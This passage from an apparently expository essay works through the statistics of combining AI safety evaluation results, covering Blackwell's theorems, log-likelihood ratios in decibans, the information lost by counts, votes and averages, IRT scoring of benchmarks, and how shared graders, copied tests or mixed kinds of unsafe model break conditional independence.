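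With more than two states, an evaluator needs to keep the whole list of probabilities. Take test D from the three-state example, which flags honest agents 50% of the time and the two kinds of misbehaving agents 80% and 20% of the time. A single run leaves the total probability of misbehaviour at two thirds whatever the result. If an evaluator runs D twice and the runs are conditionally independent, two flags give the canonical signal (27%, 69%, 4%), and one flag and one clean result give (44%, 28%, 28%). The probability of misbehaviour rises to 73% when the runs agree and falls to 56% when they disagree, because honest agents give mixed results more often than misbehaving ones. An evaluator who recorded only "two thirds" after each run could not work this out.

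Taking logarithms turns products into sums, so with two states, the log-likelihood ratio of a set of conditionally independent results is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of the separate results. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this quantity the weight of evidence in 1878. Alan Turing arrived at it independently while breaking codes in 1940 and 1941, as his wartime assistant recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979). Turing's unit was the *deciban*, ten times the logarithm to base 10 of the likelihood ratio, named after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, and Good thought that one deciban or half of one was about the smallest change in evidence that a person can feel.

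| Test | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| A | +9.0 decibans | −6.5 |
| B | +10.8 | −3.8 |
| C | +3.7 | −3.7 |

Positive numbers are evidence that the model is unsafe. A prior probability of one in ten that it is unsafe is −9.5 decibans, so a flag from A brings the odds almost to even.

For more than two states, *On Products of Experiments* (Sacksteder, 1968) scales each list so that its entries have a fixed product instead of a fixed sum. The logarithms of the entries are again a sufficient statistic. For independent tests, the lists of logarithms add without rescaling, so the standard theorems about sums of independent random quantities apply. The paper assumes that no result is impossible in one state and possible in another. Such a result would put a zero in the list, and no later evidence could change it. A zero is correct if the result really is impossible, but an evaluator who enters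 one only because the result has never happened so far risks permanently ruling out the true state.

### Combining tests and replacing them

By Blackwell's theorem 11, reducing each test to its standard experiment and then combining those experiments gives the same standard experiment as combining the raw tests. Most of the proof is in the formula for rᵢ, which depends on x and y only through p and q. In each state, p and q have the same distribution whether they come from the raw tests or from the standard experiments, so r does too.

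A developer and a government institute could therefore run separate tests on a model and exchange only canonical signals. Anyone who multiplied the signals would reach the same probability as someone who had read all the transcripts. This depends on the two organisations agreeing on the list of states. If they later split "unsafe" into "deceptive" and "careless", the old signals would be too coarse, and they would have to go back to the transcripts.

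Theorem 12 concerns replacement. If P is at least as informative as Q, then P together with a further test R is at least as informative as Q together with R, provided R is conditionally independent of both. The proof is short in terms of garbling. There is some way of adding noise to P's signal that produces Q's table. Someone with the results of P and R can add this noise to P's and leave R's alone:

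Σₓ M(y | x) × P(x | state) × R(z | state) = Q(y | state) × R(z | state)

The right-hand side is the table for Q and R together, so the pair Q and R is a garbling of the pair P and R. Replacing tests with more informative ones, one at a time, extends the result to any number of tests. Blackwell used this result in his survey problem to show that sampling k people from the rarest group is more informative than sampling any other mixture of k people from the four groups.

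Adding a test never hurts either, because leaving it out is equivalent to running an uninformative test, which is a garbling of any other test. But a replacement test has to be independent of the remaining tests as well as better than the one it replaces. Although A is more informative than C, replacing C with a second copy of A's result would lose C's evidence and add nothing.

The converse, which Blackwell wondered about, does not hold. Two runs of one test can be more informative than two runs of another even when a single run is not. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, credit Stein, Torgersen and Azrieli with examples of tests that are incomparable in single runs but comparable in repeated ones. A and B remain incomparable however many times an evaluator runs each, because an unbroken series of flags from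 B is stronger evidence of danger than A can produce, and an unbroken series of clean results from A is stronger evidence of safety than B can produce.

### The eight outcomes of A, B and C

Three tests with two results each have eight joint outcomes. If the tests are conditionally independent, the probability of each outcome is a product of entries in the three tables. For example, an unsafe model gets flags from A and B but not from C with probability 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 14.4%. The last column is the posterior when one model in ten is unsafe.

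| Flags from | If unsafe | If safe | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Canonical signal (unsafe) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 33.6% | 0.15% | 224 | 23.5 | 99.6% | 96% |
| A and B | 14.4% | 0.35% | 41 | 16.1 | 97.6% | 82% |
| A and C | 22.4% | 2.85% | 7.9 | 9.0 | 88.7% | 47% |
| B and C | 8.4% | 1.35% | 6.2 | 7.9 | 86.2% | 41% |
| A only | 9.6% | 6.65% | 1.44 | 1.6 | 59.1% | 14% |
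| B only | 3.6% | 3.15% | 1.14 | 0.6 | 53.3% | 11% |
| C only | 5.6% | 25.65% | 0.22 | −6.6 | 17.9% | 2.4% |
| none | 2.4% | 59.85% | 0.040 | −14.0 | 3.9% | 0.4% |

The three tests combined are much more informative than any one of them. Test A alone could raise the probability of danger from 10% to 47% or lower it to 2.4%, while all three together can raise it to 96% or lower it to 0.4%.

The effect of a single flag depends on which test raised it. If only A or only B flags a model, the probability that the model is unsafe rises slightly. If only C flags it, the probability falls from 10% to 2.4%, because C flags three in ten safe models, and A and B would probably have flagged an unsafe one too. When A and C flag a model and B does not, the evidence from B and C almost exactly cancels, so the posterior is 47%, the same as if the evaluator had seen only A's result.

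Turing used the average weight of evidence to judge a procedure before running it, and since weights add, so do their averages. If a model is unsafe, A contributes on average 5.9 decibans of evidence that it is, B contributes 5.0 and C 1.5, for a total of 12.4. If it is safe, the three tests together contribute on average 9.5 decibans of evidence that it is safe. The total varies widely from case to case. For unsafe models, its standard deviation is 10 decibans, nearly as large as the average. This is close to Turing's result for normally distributed weights of evidence, where the standard deviation is about three times the square root of the average. According to Good, the spread was "disconcertingly large" in radar work and equally so in Turing's.

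### What counts, votes and averages lose

People usually report the number of tests the model failed, whether it failed most of them, or an average score, rather than all eight outcomes. Each of these summaries is computed from the results alone, without using the state, so it is a garbling of the full set and cannot be more informative than the canonical signal.

A count of two flags has a likelihood ratio of 9.9, because 45.2% of unsafe models and 4.55% of safe ones get exactly two. This replaces the separate ratios of 41, 7.9 and 6.2 for the three possible pairs of flags. A count of one has a ratio of 0.53, which is mild evidence of safety, even when the flag came from A and the full results point slightly the other way. A majority vote discards more information than the count because it merges two flags with three, and one flag with none. Its detection rate is 78.8% and its false-alarm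 rate is 4.7%. Another common rule, blocking a model if any test flags it, catches 97.6% of unsafe models but also blocks 40% of safe ones, mostly because of C.

The losses depend on the decision. The table below extends the earlier release example, in which withholding a safe model incurs a loss of 1 unit. For each summary, it gives the lowest expected loss that an evaluator who receives only that summary can achieve on 1,000 models, 100 of them unsafe.

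| Cost of releasing an unsafe model | Best single test | Whether any test flagged | Majority vote | Number of flags | Canonical signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 (B) | 100 | 64 | 64 | 57 |
| 10 | 290 (A) | 385 | 254 | 254 | 211 |
| 30 | 690 (A) | 433 | 678 | 433 | 371 |

When releasing an unsafe model carries a loss of 10, an evaluator who blocks every model with at least one flag has a higher expected loss than one who runs only A. Extra tests cannot hurt an evaluator who uses their results well, but a bad summary of the results can lose more than the tests add. In principle, even the majority vote of all three tests is worse than A alone for some very finely balanced decisions, because a clean result from A has a likelihood ratio of 0.2222 and a clean vote has 0.2225.

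In this example, the average of the three canonical signals takes a different value for each of the eight outcomes, and the values come in the right order. Someone who knew the tables could therefore recover the outcome from the average and lose no information. But the average is misleading if read as a probability. Three flags average 84%, although their combined signal is 99.6%, and three clean results average 26%, although their combined signal is 3.9%. An average always lies between the lowest and highest of its inputs, while independent pieces of evidence that agree should lead to a conclusion more extreme than any of them. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves more generally that weighted averages of probability forecasts are under-confident when the weights are fixed and positive.

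With more finely graded tests, averaging also loses information, because pairs of canonical signals with the same average can combine to different values. Suppose the signals from two independent tests average 70%. If both are 70%, the combined signal is 84%. If they are 50% and 90%, it is 90%, because a signal of 50% is no evidence either way and leaves the other unchanged. If they are 41% and 99%, it is 98.6%.

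*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) argues that averaging probabilities can be a fair way for a group to reach a compromise among its members' opinions, but is not justified as a way of tracking the truth. To track the truth, it recommends multiplying probabilities if each person's opinion rests on private information, and taking a geometric average if all the opinions rest on the same information. If the three flags from A, B and C rest on separate evidence, the combined probability is 99.6%. If they all rest on the same evidence, the geometric average of the odds is about 6, which gives a probability of 86%.

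### When is a plain total enough?

For tests with two results, the sum of log-likelihood ratios is a weighted count of flags. With A, B and C, the count starts from −14.0 decibans, the evidence when no test flags the model. A flag from A adds 15.6, one from B adds 14.5 and one from C adds 7.4. Each weight is the difference between the test's two log-likelihood ratios, which is also the logarithm of its *odds ratio*:

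[detection rate / (1 − detection rate)] ÷ [false-alarm rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)]

The odds ratio is 36 for A, 28.5 for B and 5.4 for C. A plain count is sufficient exactly when every test has the same odds ratio, since all flags then have the same weight.

Tests with identical tables meet this condition. Repeated attempts by one model at one question are the usual example, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reduces them to the number correct. Tests with different tables can also meet it. A test that flags 65.5% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones also has an odds ratio of 36, so an evaluator could count its flags together with A's without losing information.

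The same weights appear in the theory of voting. Suppose voters are independent and each is right with a known probability p, whichever answer is correct. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that it is optimal to give each vote the weight log(p / (1 − p)) and choose the side with the larger total. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies this rule. Test C is a voter of this kind, with a weight of 3.7 decibans in either direction. A and B are not, because they are more accurate in one state than in the other, so a flag has a different weight from a clean result.

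Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the rule to language models that answer multiple-choice questions. With K options, a model of accuracy p gets the weight log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). They shuffle the option labels at random so that wrong answers are equally likely to fall on each wrong label. With four options and natural logarithms, a model with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 3.30, and one with 60% accuracy gets 1.50. The better model therefore outweighs two of the weaker ones that agree on a different answer. If all the models are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a plain majority vote is the best way to pick an answer. However, the winner of the vote is not a sufficient statistic, because a vote of 5 to 4 and a vote of 9 to 0 can have the same winner.

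In a benchmark, the tests are single questions and the state is the AI model's ability, which can take many values. The number of right answers is sufficient only if, for every pair of abilities, all questions have the same weight. The Rasch model meets this condition because it sets the log-odds of a right answer to θ − β, where θ is the ability and β is the question's difficulty. When we compare two abilities θ₁ and θ₂, the difficulty cancels, and every right answer has the weight θ₁ − θ₂.

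Under the Rasch model, solving a hard question counts for no more than solving an easy one. If two models have the same total and one solved a harder question, it must also have missed an easier one, and the two differences exactly offset each other.

Conversely, if the answers are conditionally independent and the total is sufficient, the Rasch model must hold. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proves this by comparing two sets of answers that are identical except that one has question j right and k wrong, and the other has the reverse. The totals are equal, so the ratio of the two probabilities cannot depend on ability. The log-odds of success on j and on k therefore differ by the same amount at every level of ability, which is the Rasch model. Reporting only the share of right answers on a benchmark, and treating it as a full summary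 of the model's ability, in effect assumes the Rasch model.

Questions often differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The *two-parameter model* gives each question a discrimination a as well as a difficulty β, and the log-odds of a right answer become a(θ − β). A right answer has the weight a(θ₁ − θ₂), which still doesn't depend on difficulty, so the sufficient statistic is the sum of the discriminations of the questions answered correctly. Suppose three questions have discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5. A model that gets only the first question right scores 2, which is higher than the 1.5 scored by a model that gets only the other two right.

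Lacourly, San Martín and colleagues (2018), in *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order*, object to such reversals. They scored 63,498 students on a 75-question mathematics test for admission to Chilean universities. Under the two-parameter model, 98% of the students ranked above at least one student who had answered at least as many questions correctly, and whose correct answers were at least as difficult when compared in order from the hardest down. One student ranked above more than 21,000 such students. Lacourly and colleagues conclude that exam boards should think hard before adopting the model, because students could find the results unfair and impossible to understand. This argument is strong for admissions but weaker when the purpose is to find out what an AI model can do, because if the two-parameter model is correct, the weighted score contains all the evidence about ability,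 while the plain total loses some of it.

The difference also appears in data from language models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits the two-parameter model to the probabilities that language models assign to correct options. The average weighted by discrimination closely follows estimated ability, while language models with similar estimated ability can have different unweighted averages. According to the paper, the close fit should not be taken as a discovery, because the equation that estimates ability forces the weighted average to agree with the estimate.

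Multiple-choice questions allow lucky guesses, and then no fixed set of weights is right for every ability. In the *three-parameter model*, which adds a probability c of guessing correctly, the best weight for a question on which the chance of success is P is

a × (P − c) / [P × (1 − c)]

according to the derivation in *Microstate Response Model* (2026), which matches a result of the statistician Allan Birnbaum from 1968. With four options and c = 25%, a question that a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly gets 96% of its full weight. If the chance is 30%, it gets only 22%, because most right answers at that level are guesses.

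Psychometricians disagree about what to do when questions have unequal weights. According to Truong and Koyejo, followers of Rasch treat his model as a requirement and remove the questions that don't fit it, arguing that those questions do not all measure the same thing. Their opponents keep the questions and fit the weights. In a safety evaluation, removing a question because it separates safe models from unsafe ones unusually well would waste useful evidence. But fitted weights are estimates, and poor estimates could do more harm than equal weights. Rasch's followers also have a point about benchmarks that mix abilities. If a benchmark measures both knowledge of chemistry and willingness to refuse, for example, two models can get the same total with opposite strengths, and no single score, weighted or not, is sufficient for both abilities.

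## What does "independent given the model" require?

Three flags from A, B and C gave a canonical signal of 99.6% because the calculation assumed that the tests were conditionally independent. Whether two tests are independent depends partly on what the evaluator holds fixed. The same two results can be correlated across all models, uncorrelated among unsafe models, and correlated again if the label "unsafe" covers two kinds of model.

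### Good tests agree across models

Suppose an evaluator runs A and B on 10,000 models, of which 1,000 are unsafe. A flags 1,700 models and B flags 1,050. If the results were unrelated across the whole group, both tests would flag about 179 of the same models. With conditional independence, B flags 60% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, whether or not A flagged them. Both tests then flag 525 of the same models, 480 unsafe and 45 safe. The overlap is larger because both results depend on whether the model is unsafe. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann draw the same distinction for voters, whose judgments are correlated because each of them responds to the truth.

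If a share π of models is unsafe, conditional independence implies that the share flagged by both tests exceeds the share expected by chance by

π × (1 − π) × (A's detection rate − A's false-alarm rate) × (B's detection rate − B's false-alarm rate)

Here the excess is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.55, or about 3.5% of all models. It is positive whenever both tests are informative and the population contains both safe and unsafe models. So if two informative tests are uncorrelated across a mixed population, they can't be conditionally independent. An evaluator who picked tests for low overall correlation would favor uninformative ones. Conditional independence depends on the correlations within the safe models and within the unsafe models, and measuring those requires some models already known to be safe or unsafe.

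### One label, several kinds of model

Two separate runs of one exact model, with fixed prompts, settings and grader, are independent, like two tosses of the same coin. They may not be independent given only that the model is unsafe, because unsafe models differ from one another.

Suppose that seven in nine unsafe models help with cyberattacks and the other two in nine help with biological weapons. All of A's prompts are about cyberattacks. A always flags the models that help with cyberattacks, but it flags those that help with biological weapons only 10% of the time, the same rate as for safe models. Its overall detection rate is 7/9 × 100% + 2/9 × 10% = 80%, so A's table is the same as before. The evaluator now runs A twice.

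| Two runs of A | If unsafe | If safe | Likelihood ratio | Product of the separate ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two flags | 78% | 1% | 78 | 64 |
| One flag | 4% | 18% | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| No flags | 18% | 81% | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Two clean results favour safety by 4.5 to 1, the same as one. After the first, the model could still be unsafe only if it is of a kind that A can't tell from safe models, so further clean runs add no evidence. Multiplying the ratios for ten clean runs would wrongly give odds of more than three million to one. One flag in two runs is evidence of safety, because if the model helped with cyberattacks, A would have flagged it in both runs. Multiplying the ratios for those two runs would wrongly favour the conclusion that the model is unsafe.

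The error comes from multiplying averages. If wₖ is the share of kind k among unsafe models, then

P(x, y | unsafe) = Σₖ wₖ × P(x | k) × P(y | k)

and this is generally different from the product of the two separate averages. For a pair of flags, the difference is the covariance of the two detection rates across kinds. When the two tests are runs of the same test, the covariance is a variance, so it can't be negative, and repeated runs agree at least as often as independent tests would.

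For two different tests the covariance can be negative, which may help the evaluator. Suppose test H uses prompts about biological weapons, always flags models that help with them, and flags 10% of all others. H's detection rate is only 30%, and multiplying the ratios for clean results from A and H gives 5.8 to 1 in favour of safety. But the two clean results together prove that the model is safe, because each rules out one of the two kinds of unsafe model.

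Fritz and colleagues observe that statisticians usually assume conditional independence because they take the state to include every relevant parameter. The labels "safe" and "unsafe" rarely do. Their example is a factory that tests metal rods by hanging a weight from them or shaking them, where the first test may damage the rod and so change the result of the second. Evaluators of AI models can usually avoid this problem by starting each test from a fresh copy of the model, but if an agent keeps its memory between tests, one test can still affect the next.

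### Adding the missing trait to the state

The remedy is to use three states: cyber, biology and safe. A flags models in these states with probability 100%, 10% and 10%, and H flags them with probability 10%, 100% and 10%. Within each state the tests are now independent, so the canonical signals multiply as usual. A clean result from A gives (0, 1/2, 1/2), and a second clean result from A doesn't change it. A clean result from H gives (1/2, 0, 1/2), and multiplying this by the signal from A gives (0, 0, 1), so the model is certain to be safe.

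The evaluator needs to know how common each kind of unsafe model is to reduce the three states back to two. If the two kinds were equally common, A's detection rate would be 55% and a clean result would favour safety by 2 to 1 instead of 4.5 to 1. Two people can therefore agree on how A performs in each of the three states and still disagree about its likelihood ratio for unsafe over safe, because that ratio depends on a prior over the kinds of unsafe model. Each result also changes that prior. After one clean result from A, all the remaining unsafe models are biology models, up from two in nine, so the original ratio no longer applies to the second run.

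Engineers have studied the same problem in networks of sensors, where each sensor must compress its reading without seeing the others. *The Sufficiency Principle for Decentralized Data Reduction* (2012) and *Decentralized Data Reduction with Quantization Constraints* (2013) introduce a hidden variable W with two properties. The readings x and y are independent given W, and the quantity of interest θ affects them only through W. If T₁ and T₂ are sufficient statistics for W at the two sensors, the factorisation criterion gives

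P(x, y | θ) = [Σ_w P(w | θ) × g₁(T₁(x), w) × g₂(T₂(y), w)] × h₁(x) × h₂(y)

The bracket depends on the readings only through T₁ and T₂, and the other factors do not depend on θ, so the pair (T₁, T₂) is sufficient for θ. Two organisations that test a model separately can still exchange canonical signals without losing information about θ, provided they compute those signals for the longer list of states.

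Some W that makes the tests independent always exists, because W can include the test results. But an evaluator would then need the probability of every combination of results, which conditioning on W was meant to avoid. A useful list of states is long enough to make the tests independent and short enough that the evaluator can find the error rates for each state.

Asking what the results have in common is one way to find what is missing from the list. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that votes are independent given guilt or innocence only if that fact is the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence every juror has seen. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four notions of independence in *Independent Opinions?* and show that the causal network behind the opinions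 determines which of them holds.

AI judges that all read the same transcript are like these jurors. Suppose a transcript is alarming for 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and each judge reads it correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other judges. The likelihood ratio is then 4.1 for one judge's flag, 7.2 for flags from two judges, and 7.9 for flags from three. Multiplying the judges' individual ratios would give 17 for two and 70 for three. The ratio can't exceed 8 however many judges flag the transcript, because an alarming transcript is only 8 times as likely to come from an unsafe model as from a safe one.

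### A copied test

Tests can also be dependent because one uses the result of the other. Adding noise to A's signal can produce a test with the same error rates as C. The table gives the likelihood ratios for A and C together when C is a separate test that is conditionally independent of A, and when C's signal is A's with noise added.

| Flags from | C independent of A | C a noisy copy of A |
|---|---|---|
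| A and C | 18.7 | 8 |
| A only | 3.4 | 8 |
| C only | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.095 | 0.22 |

If C is a copy, only A's result matters. C's error rates are the same in both cases, so studying C alone cannot show which case applies.

Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, says that test P makes test Q *redundant* if, in every decision problem, the losses attainable with both tests are the same as those attainable with P alone. This holds when P's result is a sufficient statistic for the pair, meaning that once P's result is known, Q's result has the same probabilities in every state. Being more informative is a weaker property, since A is more informative than C in both columns but makes C redundant only in the second. Börgers asks whether redundancy can be recognised from the two tests' separate tables, and this example shows that it can't.

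The link between the two properties is the choice of *coupling*, a joint table for two tests that agrees with each test's own table. Most pairs of tests have many couplings. Forré (2021), in *Transitional Conditional Independence*, proves that P is at least as informative as Q exactly when some coupling makes Q's result independent of the state once P's result is known. The theorem does not imply that the real tests have this coupling.

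*Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation* (Cheng and Börgers, 2024) studies two experts in a setting with two states and two possible opinions. It holds each expert's error rates fixed and compares all the couplings, which are the joint distributions of opinions consistent with those rates. There is always a single worst coupling, and every other coupling is more informative than it in Blackwell's sense. When one expert is better than the other for every purpose, the worst coupling makes the weaker expert's opinion a noisy copy of the better expert's. Independence is never the best coupling.

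| Coupling | How often the experts agree | Odds for the state they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy | 67% | 4 to 1 |
| Independent | 56% | 6 to 1 |
| More disagreement than independence | 45% | 16 to 1 |

The rate of agreement alone does not determine how much a second test adds, so a test that agrees less with the first does not always add more. Suppose the weaker expert dissents only when the stronger one is right. The two then agree 80% of the time, more often than with a noisy copy, yet every disagreement reveals the true state.

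### Two worthless tests that settle the question

In an extreme case, all of the evidence is in the relation between two results. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the first test reports how it landed. The second test reports the same face if the model is safe and the opposite face if it is unsafe. Each test returns heads half the time whether or not the model is safe, so each is uninformative alone and its canonical signal is always 50%. Multiplying the two signals and normalizing gives 50% again. But the results match if the model is safe and differ if it is unsafe, so together they show with certainty whether it is safe.

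Cheng and Börgers use an equivalent example and compare it to secret sharing in cryptography, which splits a secret into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010) give the example of a coded message and its key in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* Consistency checks on language models rely on a milder form of the same effect. Taken separately, a model's yes-or-no answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it may provide no evidence about the model's reliability, but a contradiction between them does.

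If half of all models are unsafe, the two coin results are uncorrelated across the population, since the chance of heads on the second test is still 50% after heads on the first. But among safe models, and likewise among unsafe ones, either result determines the other. So independence across the population is not evidence of conditional independence.

As before, adding the coin to the state fixes the multiplication. There are now four states: safe-heads, safe-tails, unsafe-heads and unsafe-tails. Heads on the first test leaves safe-heads and unsafe-heads, each with probability 1/2. Heads on the second leaves safe-heads and unsafe-tails. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities leaves only safe-heads.

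The coin example also shows why Blackwell's theorem 12, on replacing a test with a more informative one, requires independence. Test A is more informative than the second coin test, which is worthless alone. But the two coin tests together give an evaluator certainty, and replacing the second with A leaves only A's evidence.

A new test can safely replace an old one, whatever other tests the evaluator has, only if it meets a much stricter condition. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, call this condition *reveal-or-refine*. Every result of the new test must either reveal the state or determine the old test's result. The number of harmful answers meets this condition when it replaces a flag that depends only on that number, and a full transcript meets it when it replaces a score computed from the transcript. A different test with better error rates usually does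 not meet the condition.

### Two tests with one grader

Shared equipment is a more ordinary source of dependence. Suppose two tests each have A's error rates and send their transcripts to the same automatic grader. In 10% of evaluations the grader is broken and passes everything. In the other 90% it works, and the tests are conditionally independent. When the grader works, each test must flag 8/9 of unsafe models and 1/9 of safe ones to have A's rates overall.

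Two clean results can come from a broken grader or from two clean readings by a working one:

unsafe models: 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 11.1%

safe models: 0.1 + 0.9 × (8/9)² = 81.1%

| Flags | If unsafe | If safe | Likelihood ratio | If the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 71.1% | 1.1% | 64 | 64 |
| One | 17.8% | 17.8% | 1 | 1.8 |
| None | 11.1% | 81.1% | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Two clean results favour safety by 7.3 to 1, whereas multiplying their likelihood ratios as if they were independent gives 20 to 1. If one model in ten is unsafe, a model with two clean results has a 1.5% probability of being unsafe, compared with 0.5% under independence. An evaluator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one should release only below about 1%, so assuming independence would lead them to release a model they should withhold. The assumption doesn't overstate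 the evidence from two flags, because a broken grader never produces a flag.

Additional clean results from the same grader eventually weaken the evidence for safety. Three clean results favour safety by 7.2 to 1, but ten favour it by only 3.8 to 1, less than the 4.5 to 1 from a single clean result. A working grader would probably have produced at least one false alarm in ten tests, even on a safe model, so ten clean results suggest that the grader is broken. Each further clean result makes a broken grader more likely, and a broken grader's results are no evidence about the model.

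Checking the shared cause directly is much more effective. The evaluator could include a transcript so plainly harmful that a working grader always flags it. If the grader flags it, the tests are conditionally independent again, each clean result favours safety by 8 to 1, and two together favour it by 64 to 1. In that case, the one control item adds more evidence than any number of further tests with an unchecked grader.

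### What survives without independence

A sufficient statistic exists even when the tests are dependent. Blackwell proved that any test reduces to its canonical signal, and a set of tests can be treated as one test whose result is the combination of their results. Two clean results from the shared grader have a canonical signal of 12% for unsafe, and the pair of coin tests has a canonical signal of either 0% or 100%. Dependence only prevents an evaluator from using theorem 11, which assumes independence, to compute the joint signal from the separate ones. The evaluator instead needs the table of joint probabilities, which grows quickly with the number of tests. Twenty independent tests that each return a flag or no flag need 20 probabilities per state, while twenty dependent ones can need 1,048,575.

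Likelihood ratios also still multiply if the evaluator takes them in order and adjusts each one for the results so far:

P(x, y | state) = P(x | state) × P(y | x, state)

With the shared grader, the first clean result favours safety by 4.5 to 1. A second clean result then has probability 90.1% for safe models and 55.6% for unsafe ones, so it favours safety by only 1.6 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 7.3 to 1, as before.

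An extra test still can't hurt someone who knows the joint table. But if the dependence between tests is completely unknown, the safest policy may be to ignore most of the results. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) consider a decision maker who knows each test's error rates but nothing about how the tests depend on each other, and who wants the best worst-case guarantee. With two states and two actions, that guarantee comes from using only the single best test for the decision.

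In the worst coupling of A and B, B flags only models that A also flags. Two flags then have a likelihood ratio of 12, the same as a flag from B alone, and two clean results have a ratio of 0.22, the same as a clean result from A alone. Suppose releasing an unsafe model incurs a loss of 10 units and withholding a safe one incurs a loss of 1. The best rule for this coupling then has an expected loss of 290 units per 1,000 models, the same as with A alone, so no rule that uses B can guarantee a lower expected loss.

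With more than two actions, a second test can improve the guarantee. De Oliveira and colleagues break the decision into steps between neighbouring actions and use the best test for each step. Suppose the evaluator can also release a model with extra safeguards, at these costs:

| Action | Cost if unsafe | Cost if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 11 | 0 |
| Release with safeguards | 1 | 1 |
| Withhold | 0 | 2 |

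Moving from release to safeguards reduces the loss by 10 units if the model is unsafe and adds 1 if it is safe, and A is the better test for this choice. Moving from safeguards to withholding reduces the loss by 1 if the model is unsafe and adds 1 if it is safe, and B is the better test for that choice. The resulting rule is to release a model that neither test flags, add safeguards if only one flags it, and withhold it if both do. This rule guarantees an expected loss of at most 375 units per 1,000 models whatever the coupling, compared with 390 for the best use of A alone and 530 for B alone. With two states and n actions, such a rule needs at most n − 1 tests. With three or more states, the worst coupling can depend on the decision, and the calculation is harder.

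When there are two states, these robust rules also choose an action whenever each test result, taken alone, would make that action best. The optimal decision with independent tests can differ. If wrongly releasing and wrongly withholding a model are equally bad and one model in ten is unsafe, the probability that a model is unsafe is 47% after a flag from A alone and 21% after a flag from C alone, so release is the better choice in either case. If the tests are independent, the two flags together raise the probability to 67%, and the evaluator should withhold the model.

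Guarding against every possible coupling therefore gives up some of the benefit of independent tests. In the release decision with a cost of 10, A, B and C guarantee an expected cost of at most 290 units per 1,000 models, while independent tests used optimally would reduce it to 211. The worst case also includes couplings that an evaluator can often rule out, such as C being a copy of A when the two tests had different writers and different graders. An evaluator who knows this should use it, and can calculate the ratios under the most pessimistic coupling that is still plausible.

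## Can many weak tests replace a few strong ones?

A flag from test C multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by only 2.3, compared with 8 for a flag from A. But if C is cheap, an evaluator could run it many times instead of running A once. Seven conditionally independent runs of C are at least as informative as one run of A for every decision. Repetition can also change which of two tests is better. If the harm is rare, however, an evaluator may need thousands of clean results to match one strong test.

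### How evidence accumulates

A run of C contributes an average of 1.5 decibans of evidence for the correct state, so ten independent runs contribute an average of 15 and forty contribute 59. The standard deviation of the total grows more slowly, in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, from 3.4 decibans for one run to 11 for ten and 21 for forty. The total fails to favour the correct state 15% of the time after ten runs, but only 0.6% after forty.

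Error probabilities fall exponentially, at a rate that follows from a theorem Harald Cramér published in 1938. For two states, take the smallest value, over all t between 0 and 1, of

Σₓ P(x | unsafe)ᵗ × P(x | safe)¹⁻ᵗ

In a long series, each further run multiplies the probability of a wrong conclusion by roughly this number, which is 0.71 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.92 for C. Halving that probability therefore takes about two more runs of A, three of B or eight of C. A single run of C is wrong 30% of the time, and a majority vote over runs of C is wrong 16% of the time with five runs, 2.6% with 21 and 0.14% with 51.

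### Matching one run of A

We return to the release decision, with one model in ten unsafe and a loss of 1 for withholding a safe model. The table gives the lowest expected total loss for 1,000 models.

| Evidence | Releasing an unsafe model costs 10 | Releasing an unsafe model costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One run of A | 290 | 690 |
| One run of C | 570 | 900 |
| Three runs of C | 410 | 672 |
| Five runs of C | 310 | 517 |
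| Six runs of C | 301 | 442 |
| Seven runs of C | 240 | 404 |

Matching A takes three runs of C when the cost is 30 and seven when it is 10. If the model is unsafe, a run of A provides on average only about four times as many decibans as a run of C, so comparing averages would give too small a number in the second case.

Seven runs are also enough for every other decision. At A's false-alarm rate of 10%, seven runs of C can detect 81% of unsafe models, compared with A's 80%. Six runs can detect only 77%. But no number of runs of C could replace a test that sometimes proves a model unsafe, because any finite series of results from C leaves some doubt.

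### When repetition changes the ranking

Two tests that are incomparable when each is run once can become comparable when each is repeated, which answers a question Blackwell asked in 1951. The first example is usually credited to a 1951 paper by Charles Stein, which Mu and colleagues report they could not obtain. Erik Torgersen published another example in 1970, and Yaron Azrieli published a simple family of examples in 2014.

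One pair of tests from Azrieli's family consists of an *intermittent* test and a *steady* one. The intermittent test gives no result half the time, and when it does give one, it identifies the correct state 80% of the time. The steady test always gives a result and is right 69.5% of the time. The table shows how often the best guess is wrong if the states are equally likely.

| Runs of each test | Intermittent | Steady |
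|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 27.5% | 30.5% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 18.9% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 17.0% |

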